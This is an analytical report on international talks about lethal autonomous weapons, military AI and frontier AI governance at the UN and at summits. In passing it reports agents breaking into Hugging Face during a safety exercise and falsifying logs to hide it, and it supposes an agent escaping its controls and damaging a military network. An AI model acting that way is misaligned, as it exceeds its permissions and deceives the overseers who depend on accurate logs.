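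The group met for 30 days over the three years. At the second session of 2024, In den Bosch introduced his rolling text, and delegations spent the rest of the mandate arguing over it. Varella (2024) wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* after that session that the group could not be further from a meaningful outcome. But by September 2025, 42 states were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

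One of the longest disputes at that session was over the word "identify". The chair's text described a weapon that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention, and some delegations wanted it to say "identify, select and engage". The longer phrase can narrow the definition. If a weapon has to do all three by itself to count, a government could argue that its drone is excluded because an operator or a separate sensor identifies the target. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows that the longer phrase was in the provisional text by December.

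### What the group agreed in September 2026

On Friday, the last day of the final session, the delegations still had not agreed on a report. The chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight while its official date stays the same. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

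Earlier that day, In den Bosch had stated for the record that he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. Under such a definition, a manufacturer could avoid coverage by describing an autonomous drone as a reconnaissance aircraft that also carries explosives.

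He also explained how the definition applies to groups of targets. Suppose an officer studies surveillance footage, picks out a column of six tanks and launches munitions that can only divide those six among themselves. These munitions would probably fall outside the definition, because the officer has chosen the group. Munitions that can search a valley for an hour and attack any tank they find would fall within it, because the officer has chosen only a category of target and the munitions select which tanks to strike.

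The elements follow what diplomats call a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons, and the second permits the rest but regulates how armed forces may use them. Most governments that want new rules favour this structure, partly because it lets them keep weapons they already own, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. They still disagree about how much the first tier should prohibit.

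The draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 gives a good picture of both tiers. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, goes through its main provisions:

- The first tier prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires.
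- The second tier required human judgment and control over the weapons that remained, and set out four specific measures for exercising it.
- The second tier also required testing in realistic and changing conditions. The functions that identify, select and engage targets had to be adequately predictable and reliable.

The ICRC considered this draft good enough to start negotiations, but it wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other would have restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Earlier versions of the rolling text had included this restriction, but the chair dropped it.

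The draft became weaker in the final week. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas the draft had covered all international law, including the human rights law that governs the use of force by police. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegations to preserve several provisions, including those on predictability and explainability.

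In den Bosch gave a more favourable account a week later. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told the preparatory committee that the elements still require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This requirement overlaps with predictability but is easier for the manufacturer to meet, because nobody has to be able to trace or explain why the weapon selected a particular target. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

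### What the elements say about human control

Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The group settled on a different phrase, "control and human judgment", and agreed that such control is needed to comply with international law in armed conflict. The elements also describe how people should exercise it.

This is probably the group's most important result. The agreed wording is closer to Austria's view that the law already requires human control than to the American view that human control is useful guidance. But neither the United States nor Russia formally objected to the wording.

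However, a statement by Türkiye just before the adoption shows how little a state might take itself to be conceding. Its delegate put on record that:

- "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law;
- it does not require direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand;
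- wherever the text says "must", it refers only to obligations that a state already has;
- the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

On this reading, an officer who approves a search area, a target type and a time limit has exercised control, even if the weapon then picks its targets alone. Austria would presumably want more. Both governments could join the consensus on the same wording, which leaves open what the officer has to do. At the preparatory committee, Russia took a position similar to Türkiye's. It said that human control was important and that each state should decide what form it takes.

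### Does existing law suffice?

The United States and Russia oppose a new binding instrument because they think existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Humanitarian law already applies to every attack in war, whether soldiers use a rifle or a swarm of drones, and a weapon that its users cannot direct at a military target is already unlawful. On this view, commanders need help applying the rules to unfamiliar machines, and a voluntary document can provide it. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the American delegation made this case in 2021, saying that a non-binding text would clarify what the law requires and promote responsible conduct. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with humanitarian law, so new restrictions might do harm.

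The ICRC, by contrast, writes in its working paper that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violating the law. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands changes from a lawful target to a protected person. A human attacker can see this and must hold fire, but a weapon that reacts to the shape or heat of a body may not detect the change, and the person who launched it may be many miles away.

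Objects raise a similar difficulty. A tank is a military objective by nature and remains one, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops. An autonomous weapon sent to strike the bus may arrive after the troops have got off and kill civilian passengers instead. The ICRC has proposed limiting such weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would rule out this attack.

An American lawyer could point out that both attacks are already illegal if the commander should have foreseen the outcome. But this standard relies on the commander to judge, under pressure and perhaps without knowing how the software works, whether the risk of a mistake is acceptable. A specific rule against targeting people would settle that question in advance, but it would also forbid some otherwise lawful attacks that might have spared civilians.

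The other main argument for new rules is that existing law leaves a gap in accountability. Humanitarian law binds states and individuals, and a machine can't stand trial. If an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance that nobody intended to attack, prosecutors may find no person with the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. The gap is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest, because the state that used the weapon remains responsible under international law. But a treaty could still require states to assign responsibility to a particular commander before each use, which the general law does not explicitly do.

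The CCW's history counts against the claim that general law makes specific rules unnecessary. Before 1995 the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and governments could have argued indefinitely about whether this covered blinding lasers. Instead they adopted a protocol banning them. But blinding lasers were easy to describe and few armies needed them, whereas engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, and the states that lead in it expect large advantages from it.

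The American argument works well against much of the September text, which mostly restates existing law, but not against the ICRC's two additions, which deliberately go beyond it. The real objection to the additions is that armed forces would have to give something up, and governments should debate whether the additions are worth that.

Even if the elements only restate the law, the United States and Russia have reasons to object to putting them in a treaty. One is that states do not all have the same obligations. Türkiye pointed out that it never joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on targeting and on reviewing new weapons. The United States never joined it either. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore bind both countries to rules that other states already accept. Any treaty would also be a starting point for stricter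 amendments.

On the other side, the ICRC and Secretary-General Guterres jointly called in 2023 for binding rules to be concluded by 2026, and they renewed the appeal in August 2026. Around 100 countries support regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, according to Africanews. Austria argued at the preparatory committee that without common rules every country will interpret the law in its own way.

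### The votes in the General Assembly

Since 2023 the supporters of new rules have also taken the subject to the General Assembly each year. These are the votes in the First Committee:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The totals have hardly changed, but the resolutions have called for more. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General. The second set up informal consultations, held in New York in May 2025 and open to the many UN members that have never joined the CCW. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the fourth called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that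 campaigns for a treaty.

The United States' position has changed more than the vote totals. It voted for the resolution in 2023 and against it in 2025 and 2026. Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against it on 29 October 2026. North Korea is not a party to the CCW, but any of the other four opponents could use the consensus rule in Geneva to block what 163 states had asked for in New York.

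The 163 states that voted for the resolution did not necessarily all support a treaty. The resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could also vote for it. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had explicitly supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. That is a majority of the convention's parties and up from 42 a year earlier, but less than half the number of states that voted for the resolution.

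Russia has objected to the Assembly's involvement since 2023, when it described the first draft resolution as an attempt to undermine the CCW group. At the preparatory committee in September 2026 it said again that discussing these weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive. Its concern is understandable because the Assembly can act by majority. The threat of moving the subject there probably gives the other states some leverage in Geneva, and Russia has reason to keep the CCW talks alive.

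### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Russia wanted a new mandate that kept the group as a forum for discussions. Austria said another mandate of that kind would solve nothing. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to all, and the United Kingdom for one with broad support.

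In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiations and have a draft protocol ready in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, circulated a version with a slower timetable on 23 October. He and the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, then began private consultations with the missions in Geneva. The table compares the two proposals with what the parties adopted.

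| | Seven countries | Schialer | Adopted mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a draft protocol | Negotiate a draft protocol | Elaborate an instrument, by consensus |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Meeting time | 25 days | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Not given in press reports |
| Legal form | Binding on states that join | Binding on states that join | Open; the group is to recommend one |

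Schialer's proposal gave the opponents an extra year. It also offered more meeting time in total, 30 days compared with the first proposal's 25. But it kept the protocol, and according to Løvold, the United States and Russia had both made clear that they preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol and open-ended discussions to negotiations.

The conference ran past its last scheduled day and finished early on Saturday, 21 November. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that Thöni told reporters some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on another. The mandate also dropped the draft protocol. Under the consensus rule, supporters of the original wording could not outvote the objectors. If they had refused the weaker wording, there would have been no mandate, and the expert group would have lapsed at the end of the year.

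Press accounts of the new mandate differ in emphasis. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described a softened agreement to extend discussions for two years. Anews described a two-year process to develop an instrument, and quoted Thöni as saying that the CCW had agreed to "launch the elaboration" of one. Yeni Şafak reported the agreed verb as "develop", while other English-language reports used "elaborate". RTS broadcasts in French, so both verbs are probably just translations of *élaborer*.

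The verb in the group's mandate matters less than the coverage suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. Diplomats argue over the wording of a text whether they are told to elaborate it or negotiate it. But the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the group on autonomous weapons does not know whether it is writing one.

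The new mandate also looks different when compared with earlier official mandates instead of the October proposals, because each mandate has gone a little further than the one before. In 2021 the parties asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations (2022) report. In 2023 they asked it to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they used "elaborate" again, this time for the instrument itself. Several armies began to use autonomous weapons over the same period.

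Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically, but stressed that a binding instrument remained possible. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, had wanted a treaty concluded by then. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road". According to Løvold, Stop Killer Robots had urged states before the conference to reject any mandate that did not specify an outcome. The states that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway, perhaps because they valued two more years of talks that included the United States and Russia.

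The conference also failed at the more routine task of reviewing how well states are carrying out the convention and its existing protocols. Procedural disputes prevented the review, which Nakamitsu called very unfortunate at a time of growing conflict. Because the parties could not agree to discuss compliance with the existing rules, they are in a poor position to supervise new ones, whatever the merits of the new mandate.

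By 2028 the group has to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. It works by consensus, so any party that refused to "negotiate" in 2026 can also block that recommendation.

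## How far have talks on other military uses of AI come?

The expert group on autonomous weapons deals only with weapons that can attack targets on their own. For other military uses of AI, governments have produced a set of voluntary principles outside the UN and three General Assembly resolutions. The principles drew about 60 endorsements at their peak, and the resolutions mostly arrange further discussion. In June 2026 governments held the first UN meeting on the whole subject, where they agreed to continue talks but on little else. The United States helped start this work in 2023 but had mostly turned against it by 2026.

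### Why targeting aids fall outside the talks on weapons

A decision-support system can suggest targets without being an autonomous weapon. Suppose an intelligence unit feeds drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images into a program, which picks out 40 buildings as probable command posts. An officer approves 30 of them, and pilots bomb those. The program does not meet the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon because a human chose to attack each building.

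*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI system, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun, by contrast, shoots down incoming missiles largely by itself but runs on an optimisation algorithm that does not count as AI, according to Afina and Mannsperger in *Benchmark I*, a report on a 2025 conference held by the UN research institute UNIDIR. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore cover the Goalkeeper but not Maven.

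This boundary makes sense for a convention on particular weapons, because a program that sorts information is hard to treat as a weapon. But the person who makes the final decision may barely review the program's output. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited Israeli intelligence officers as saying that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target in Gaza by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that its analysts had to examine targets independently. If the officers' account is right, their approval was a weak safeguard. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons could encourage armies to keep a human in the process just for show.

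### The summits and the Political Declaration

Two voluntary efforts on these wider uses began in February 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with the first in The Hague. At that summit, the United States first presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it opened for endorsement later that year.

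| Text | Place and date | Endorsed by | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action | The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Invites states to write national strategies and principles; stresses human oversight |
| Political Declaration | Washington, November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Ten measures for armed forces |
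| REAIM Blueprint for Action | Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Humans stay responsible and accountable, with appropriate involvement in the use of force |
| REAIM recommendations | A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | Closer risk assessment, clear chains of command, testing and training |

The Political Declaration is the most practical of these texts. A state that endorsed it and then bought the targeting program described above would be expected to:

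- take steps such as a legal review to make sure that it uses the program lawfully;
- have senior officials oversee the program if errors could have grave consequences;
- test it for the specific job it is meant to do;
- train officers to understand its limits and to resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily;
- be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

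An army that took these steps seriously would probably make fewer mistakes. But the declaration sets no minimum time for approving a target. It also doesn't require states to publish their reviews or test results, so other governments can't tell which states are following it.

Support for the summits fell over time. China endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 one. The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026, and Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the roughly 80 states present signed its recommendations. The organisers had tried to broaden the process. Spain hosted the meeting with the two founders, and UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) lists France and Kenya among the partner governments.

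The loss of the United States matters most. In November 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that Washington welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI outside the UN, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Three months later it declined to sign a voluntary text negotiated outside the UN, so it cannot be objecting only to the forum. The Trump administration may still prefer talks that it leads, but the Political Declaration was US-led and relied on American diplomats to recruit new endorsers.

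### From a request for views to a three-day meeting

The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2024. Every UN member has a seat in the Assembly's First Committee, whereas a summit's hosts choose whom to invite, and the Dutch had not invited Russia to The Hague. That December, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons. Afina and Mannsperger consider the resolution's scope a landmark because it ranged from command and intelligence to logistics, training and cyber operations. The United States voted for the resolution and Russia voted against it.

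In the resulting report of June 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, states saw benefits in speed, precision and lower error rates than humans. The states named 11 priorities for further talks, including common definitions, confidence-building and systems that directly support combat. The report also noted concern that initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the Political Declaration, could fragment the work and undermine more inclusive efforts.

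The second resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $78,000, mostly for interpretation and documents. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) says it had to write a factual summary for the First Committee, but participants did not have to agree on its text.

Even so, after the First Committee voted on the resolution, the American delegate said that his government would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". He warned that the resolution could be a first step towards a global regime with central control over the technology and over American forces. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that the United States was one of five states to vote against the resolution in the Assembly's plenary,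 along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

Concern about central control is hard to take seriously as an objection to a three-day meeting. It is slightly more plausible as a prediction about where such meetings lead, because the Dutch delegate said the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. But the UN's cyber talks went from a 15-member expert group to a permanent body over two decades and still produced no new legal obligation, so central control looks a long way off.

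Russia objected to the word "responsible". Its delegate said that the concept was exclusively Western and that its criteria were unknown to humanitarian law. He also said that the text exaggerated the risks of a technology that could reduce errors and miscalculation. He predicted that the exchanges would repeat well-known positions, and suggested holding them at no extra cost in the UN Disarmament Commission, an existing body that includes all UN member states.

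Some states that voted for the resolution had similar complaints. Mexico disliked the repeated use of "responsible" before member states had agreed on what it meant, and said countries already using military AI had an advantage over the rest in these discussions. It also regretted the resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt wanted stronger wording on human control too, and thought the text should not give AI's opportunities the same weight as its dangers. India supported the resolution but rejected its references to human rights law, arguing that humanitarian law governs armed conflict.

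Mexico and Russia both criticized the word "responsible", but Mexico wants a standard that would restrain the armies now using AI, while Russia wants to avoid new standards, or at least those written by Western governments. A more precise term might satisfy Mexico, but it would probably make the text less acceptable to Russia.

### What happened in June 2026

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Before they began, UNODA (2026) held a webinar on the different meanings engineers and diplomats give to terms such as "accuracy", "explainability" and "human control". This was useful preparation, because an engineer may call a system 95% accurate when it labelled 95% of test images correctly, while an officer might take the figure to mean that 95% of strikes will hit lawful targets.

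According to Klare, many participants shared the concern in the Secretary-General's report about rushed decisions and unintended escalation, and feared more civilian deaths. Some also worried about AI in nuclear command, and many stressed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The meeting did not adopt these views as a common position.

Participants disagreed about what to do about the risks. Some favoured a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which would go much further than anything the expert group on autonomous weapons has considered. Others proposed exchanges of information, or a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, a brief based on her remarks at the meeting, Argüello (2026) argued for building up national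 expertise because the dangers may come from interactions among systems, suppliers, operators and crises, which no state can manage alone.

The absence of the United States weakened the discussion. The country had just used Maven in a war, and its officers could have told the other delegations how they checked the system's suggestions. Without them, participants had to rely on outside experts and press reports for information about the most important recent case.

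Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful but did not settle on a format. The Secretary-General had recommended a dedicated process in 2025, while Russia and Belarus preferred existing bodies. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, saw the exchanges as a possible route to a single, more permanent forum that would unite the scattered talks, but they expected the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to make this difficult. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to use the following months to consider options for the Assembly.

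### The "structured dialogue"

The First Committee adopted the third resolution on 30 October 2026 with the support of 171 states, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, on the South Korean government's website. A year earlier, 167 states had backed the second resolution in the plenary. The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

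In UN usage, a dialogue is usually a lighter arrangement than a working group. "Structured" normally means that delegations speak on a fixed list of topics, perhaps over several meetings, instead of reading general statements. In a session on targeting aids, for example, governments might explain how they test such systems and train their users. A chair or the secretariat can then summarise the answers. This would be an improvement on the June meeting, where delegates tried to cover topics ranging from logistics to nuclear war in three days.

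States do not negotiate commitments in a dialogue unless its mandate requires it. The format also helps explain the large majority, because a government can support further discussion whether it wants a treaty, voluntary guidelines or nothing at all. The sponsors kept the word "responsible", so states will presumably keep arguing over its meaning in the dialogue.

### AI in nuclear command

In December 2025, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It was the first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons voted against it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

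The resolution demanded human control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also encouraged states to study the dangers together, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. For example, false or corrupted data could mislead leaders into launching nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* urged states to support the resolution but pointed out that it does not necessarily rule out AI in nuclear command.

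At least three of the opponents had already accepted the central principle. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France told the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording is about as broad as the Assembly's. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

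So these three governments probably objected to the source of the demand and the terms attached to it. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the resolution's original sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. All six have joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state rejects that treaty. Their text presented human control as a temporary measure until nuclear weapons are abolished. Britain and France regard nuclear deterrence as a continuing policy and would not want to endorse that position. They may also have feared that "oversight" would invite questions about some of their most secret systems. Klare connects the American vote with President Trump's goal of dominance in AI.

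France and the United Kingdom might therefore support a text without the reference to abolition, though some of the 118 states that want disarmament could withdraw their support. The text would still need the support of Russia, which has made no public pledge as specific as the one the three Western powers made in 2022.

### UNIDIR's centre and forum

In June 2026 UNIDIR founded a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that its director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. The United States and Russia had voted against both 2025 resolutions. Perhaps they find a research institute easier to support because it cannot give them instructions or hold a vote that they might lose.

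The centre planned to launch a forum on military AI on 22 October to bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society. Geiss was vague about what it would do. The REAIM summits had brought states and companies together since 2023, and UNIDIR had run a smaller round table with support from Microsoft since 2024, so ETV Bharat overstates how new the forum is when it calls it the first international one for the key players. The centre's main advantage over these earlier efforts is that it is permanent.

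Its most concrete project is a "framework of responsible industry behaviour" for companies that supply military AI. UNIDIR planned to consult defence technology firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Geiss argued that their design decisions determine whether a system is reliable and can operate within the law. This is a sensible reason to include them, because by the time a commander receives a targeting program, its makers have already decided whether it displays a confidence level for each target and whether it records who approved what.

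The framework will consist of voluntary guidelines. UNIDIR (2026) told prospective partners that taking part implied neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. These terms should attract more companies, but they also let a firm get good publicity without changing its products. The companies will help write the guidance for their own industry, and they have an interest in keeping it cheap to follow.

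Defence ministries could solve part of this problem through procurement. If a ministry wrote the guidelines into its contracts, a supplier would have to follow them or lose the sale, even without a treaty. UNIDIR seems to have considered this, since its report for the A Coruña summit includes an exercise on procurement and on ways to check that systems are safe.

### What has changed in national practice?

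There is more evidence of governments writing policies than of armies changing how they fight. The United States adopted a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and ethical principles for military AI in 2020. The Political Declaration largely offered this existing practice to other countries, so it can't have changed US practice much.

The Netherlands published a defence AI strategy in 2023, a few months after it hosted the first summit. According to Afina and Mannsperger, the strategy starts with logistics and business operations, where the data are in better order, before moving on to intelligence and military decisions. Dutch personnel also take part in exercises that compare their decisions with and without AI, which is a good way to find out whether officers trust a program too much. Singapore has adopted principles that require military AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe.

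The clearest sign that the talks have had influence beyond their organisers is in Southeast Asia. In February 2024 Singapore co-hosted regional consultations, where Asian governments identified building their own expertise as the first step. A year later Southeast Asian defence ministers committed to exchanging information and good practice on military AI. The timing suggests that the international talks helped, but these governments might have cooperated anyway.

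China's main complaint is about trust. At UNIDIR's 2025 conference, it argued that American export controls looked like an attempt to contain its development, and that rival powers that don't trust each other would build AI in isolation. More principles on training and testing would not address this complaint.

Outsiders don't know how long American officers spent on each target that Maven suggested in Iran, how often they rejected its suggestions, or whether they had trained to do so. Neither the REAIM texts nor the Political Declaration requires governments to disclose this information. States could use the structured dialogue to ask for such figures, at least in a form that reveals no operational secrets, but the United States, which has the most relevant experience, did not take part in June.

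## Can working groups deal with the most advanced civilian AI?

When governments discuss autonomous weapons or targeting programs, they are discussing things their own armies buy and use. But private companies build frontier AI and sell it to almost anyone, and most governments find out what a new model can do when the public does. The UN now has a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on civilian AI, which can give states a shared understanding of the technology and a place to discuss it. Neither can examine unreleased models or make a company report an accident. Government testing institutes have better access, but China is not part of their network. The United States and China began direct talks in September 2026 and have so far settled few details.

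### Why frontier AI is the hardest case

To keep a promise about a frontier model, a state has to get a company to comply through law, contract or persuasion, whereas it can order its army to give up a weapon. Most of the leading companies are American and most of the rest are Chinese, so the other 191 UN members depend on the US and Chinese governments to apply any rule they agree on.

The same model also serves peaceful and hostile users. A hospital might ask it to find weaknesses in the hospital's network in order to fix them, and an extortionist might make the same request to prepare an attack. The AI company may be able to tell the two apart by looking at the customer's account and earlier requests, but a foreign inspector would not have that information.

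AI capabilities also change faster than UN mandates. States agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, settled the terms in August 2025, appointed the panel's members in February 2026 to serve until February 2029, and held the first Dialogue in July 2026. When this process began, people mostly used the leading models to answer questions in a chat window. By July 2026, companies were running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise that month and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

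A broad mandate partly helps a working group keep up with AI. The UN's cyber group took up AI without asking for a new mandate, and the scientific panel can cover whatever has happened since its last report. Agreeing on what to do takes longer. In November 2026 a Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told the Security Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack. A group that meets for two weeks a year can recommend how companies and governments should prepare for such attacks, but it cannot help manage one.

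### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up both bodies without a vote. The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They can brief the Assembly up to twice a year, as its president explained in a United Nations transcript. The first report was due in time for the Dialogue in July 2026.

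The obvious model for the UN's AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also reviews published research instead of doing its own. But climate scientists can work from public records of temperature, ice and rainfall, while much of the best evidence about frontier AI is in internal test results and incident logs that belong to the companies. The AI panel can use what companies publish but has no right to the rest.

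The panel's reports could still be valuable. A health ministry in a country without an AI industry can't easily judge a company's claim that its model can't help someone make a pathogen. An independent group could explain which tests support the claim and whether anyone outside the company has repeated them. The United Kingdom asked the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The request was sensible because a report that played down a real dispute about dangerous capabilities would be worse than one that set out both positions.

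The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva, and the second is due in New York in 2027. The Dialogue's main product is a summary by the chairs, so participants can raise a danger without having to agree on a response.

The terms of reference encourage voluntary contributions to help developing countries attend, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, at the session starting in September 2027. The bodies could therefore end or change considerably after only two Dialogues.

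A July 2025 draft of the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited their activities to "the non-military domain". Besides splitting the oversight of a model that banks and a defence ministry both buy, this leaves other security questions without a clear home:

- An intelligence service uses a commercial model to break into foreign networks. The Global Mechanism on cyber security can discuss the attack, but it has no technical staff to study the model.
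- A company's agent escapes its controls and damages a military network. The cause is civilian and the harm is military, so a state that wanted to keep the subject off the agenda could argue that the limit applies.

Limiting the bodies to civilian AI probably made them possible, since governments with large armed forces were unlikely to let 40 outside experts examine their military systems. But the limit suits subjects such as schooling or farming better than it suits security.

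Security also competes with other subjects. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Dialogue is meant to support the UN's development goals and narrow digital divides as well as to strengthen AI governance. China wants the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Many governments are more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, and they are entitled to bring that concern to the UN. But the panel has only 40 part-time members, and working on access to AI leaves them less time for dangerous capabilities.

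### Summits and testing institutes

Outside the UN, a series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged there that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which first appeared in full in January 2025. So the UN panel was the second group to take on much of this work, but the first to answer to all UN members.

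The Seoul summit in May 2024 was probably the most useful for security, because companies made commitments there in their own names. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. Most of the large Western developers later published one. Nobody can force a company to follow its framework, and companies can rewrite them, but outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with the framework it published.

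The later summits moved away from safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. A year later in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a text that dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI altogether at the same meeting. The wider participation was an achievement for India, but the text set very few expectations for a company about to release a dangerous model.

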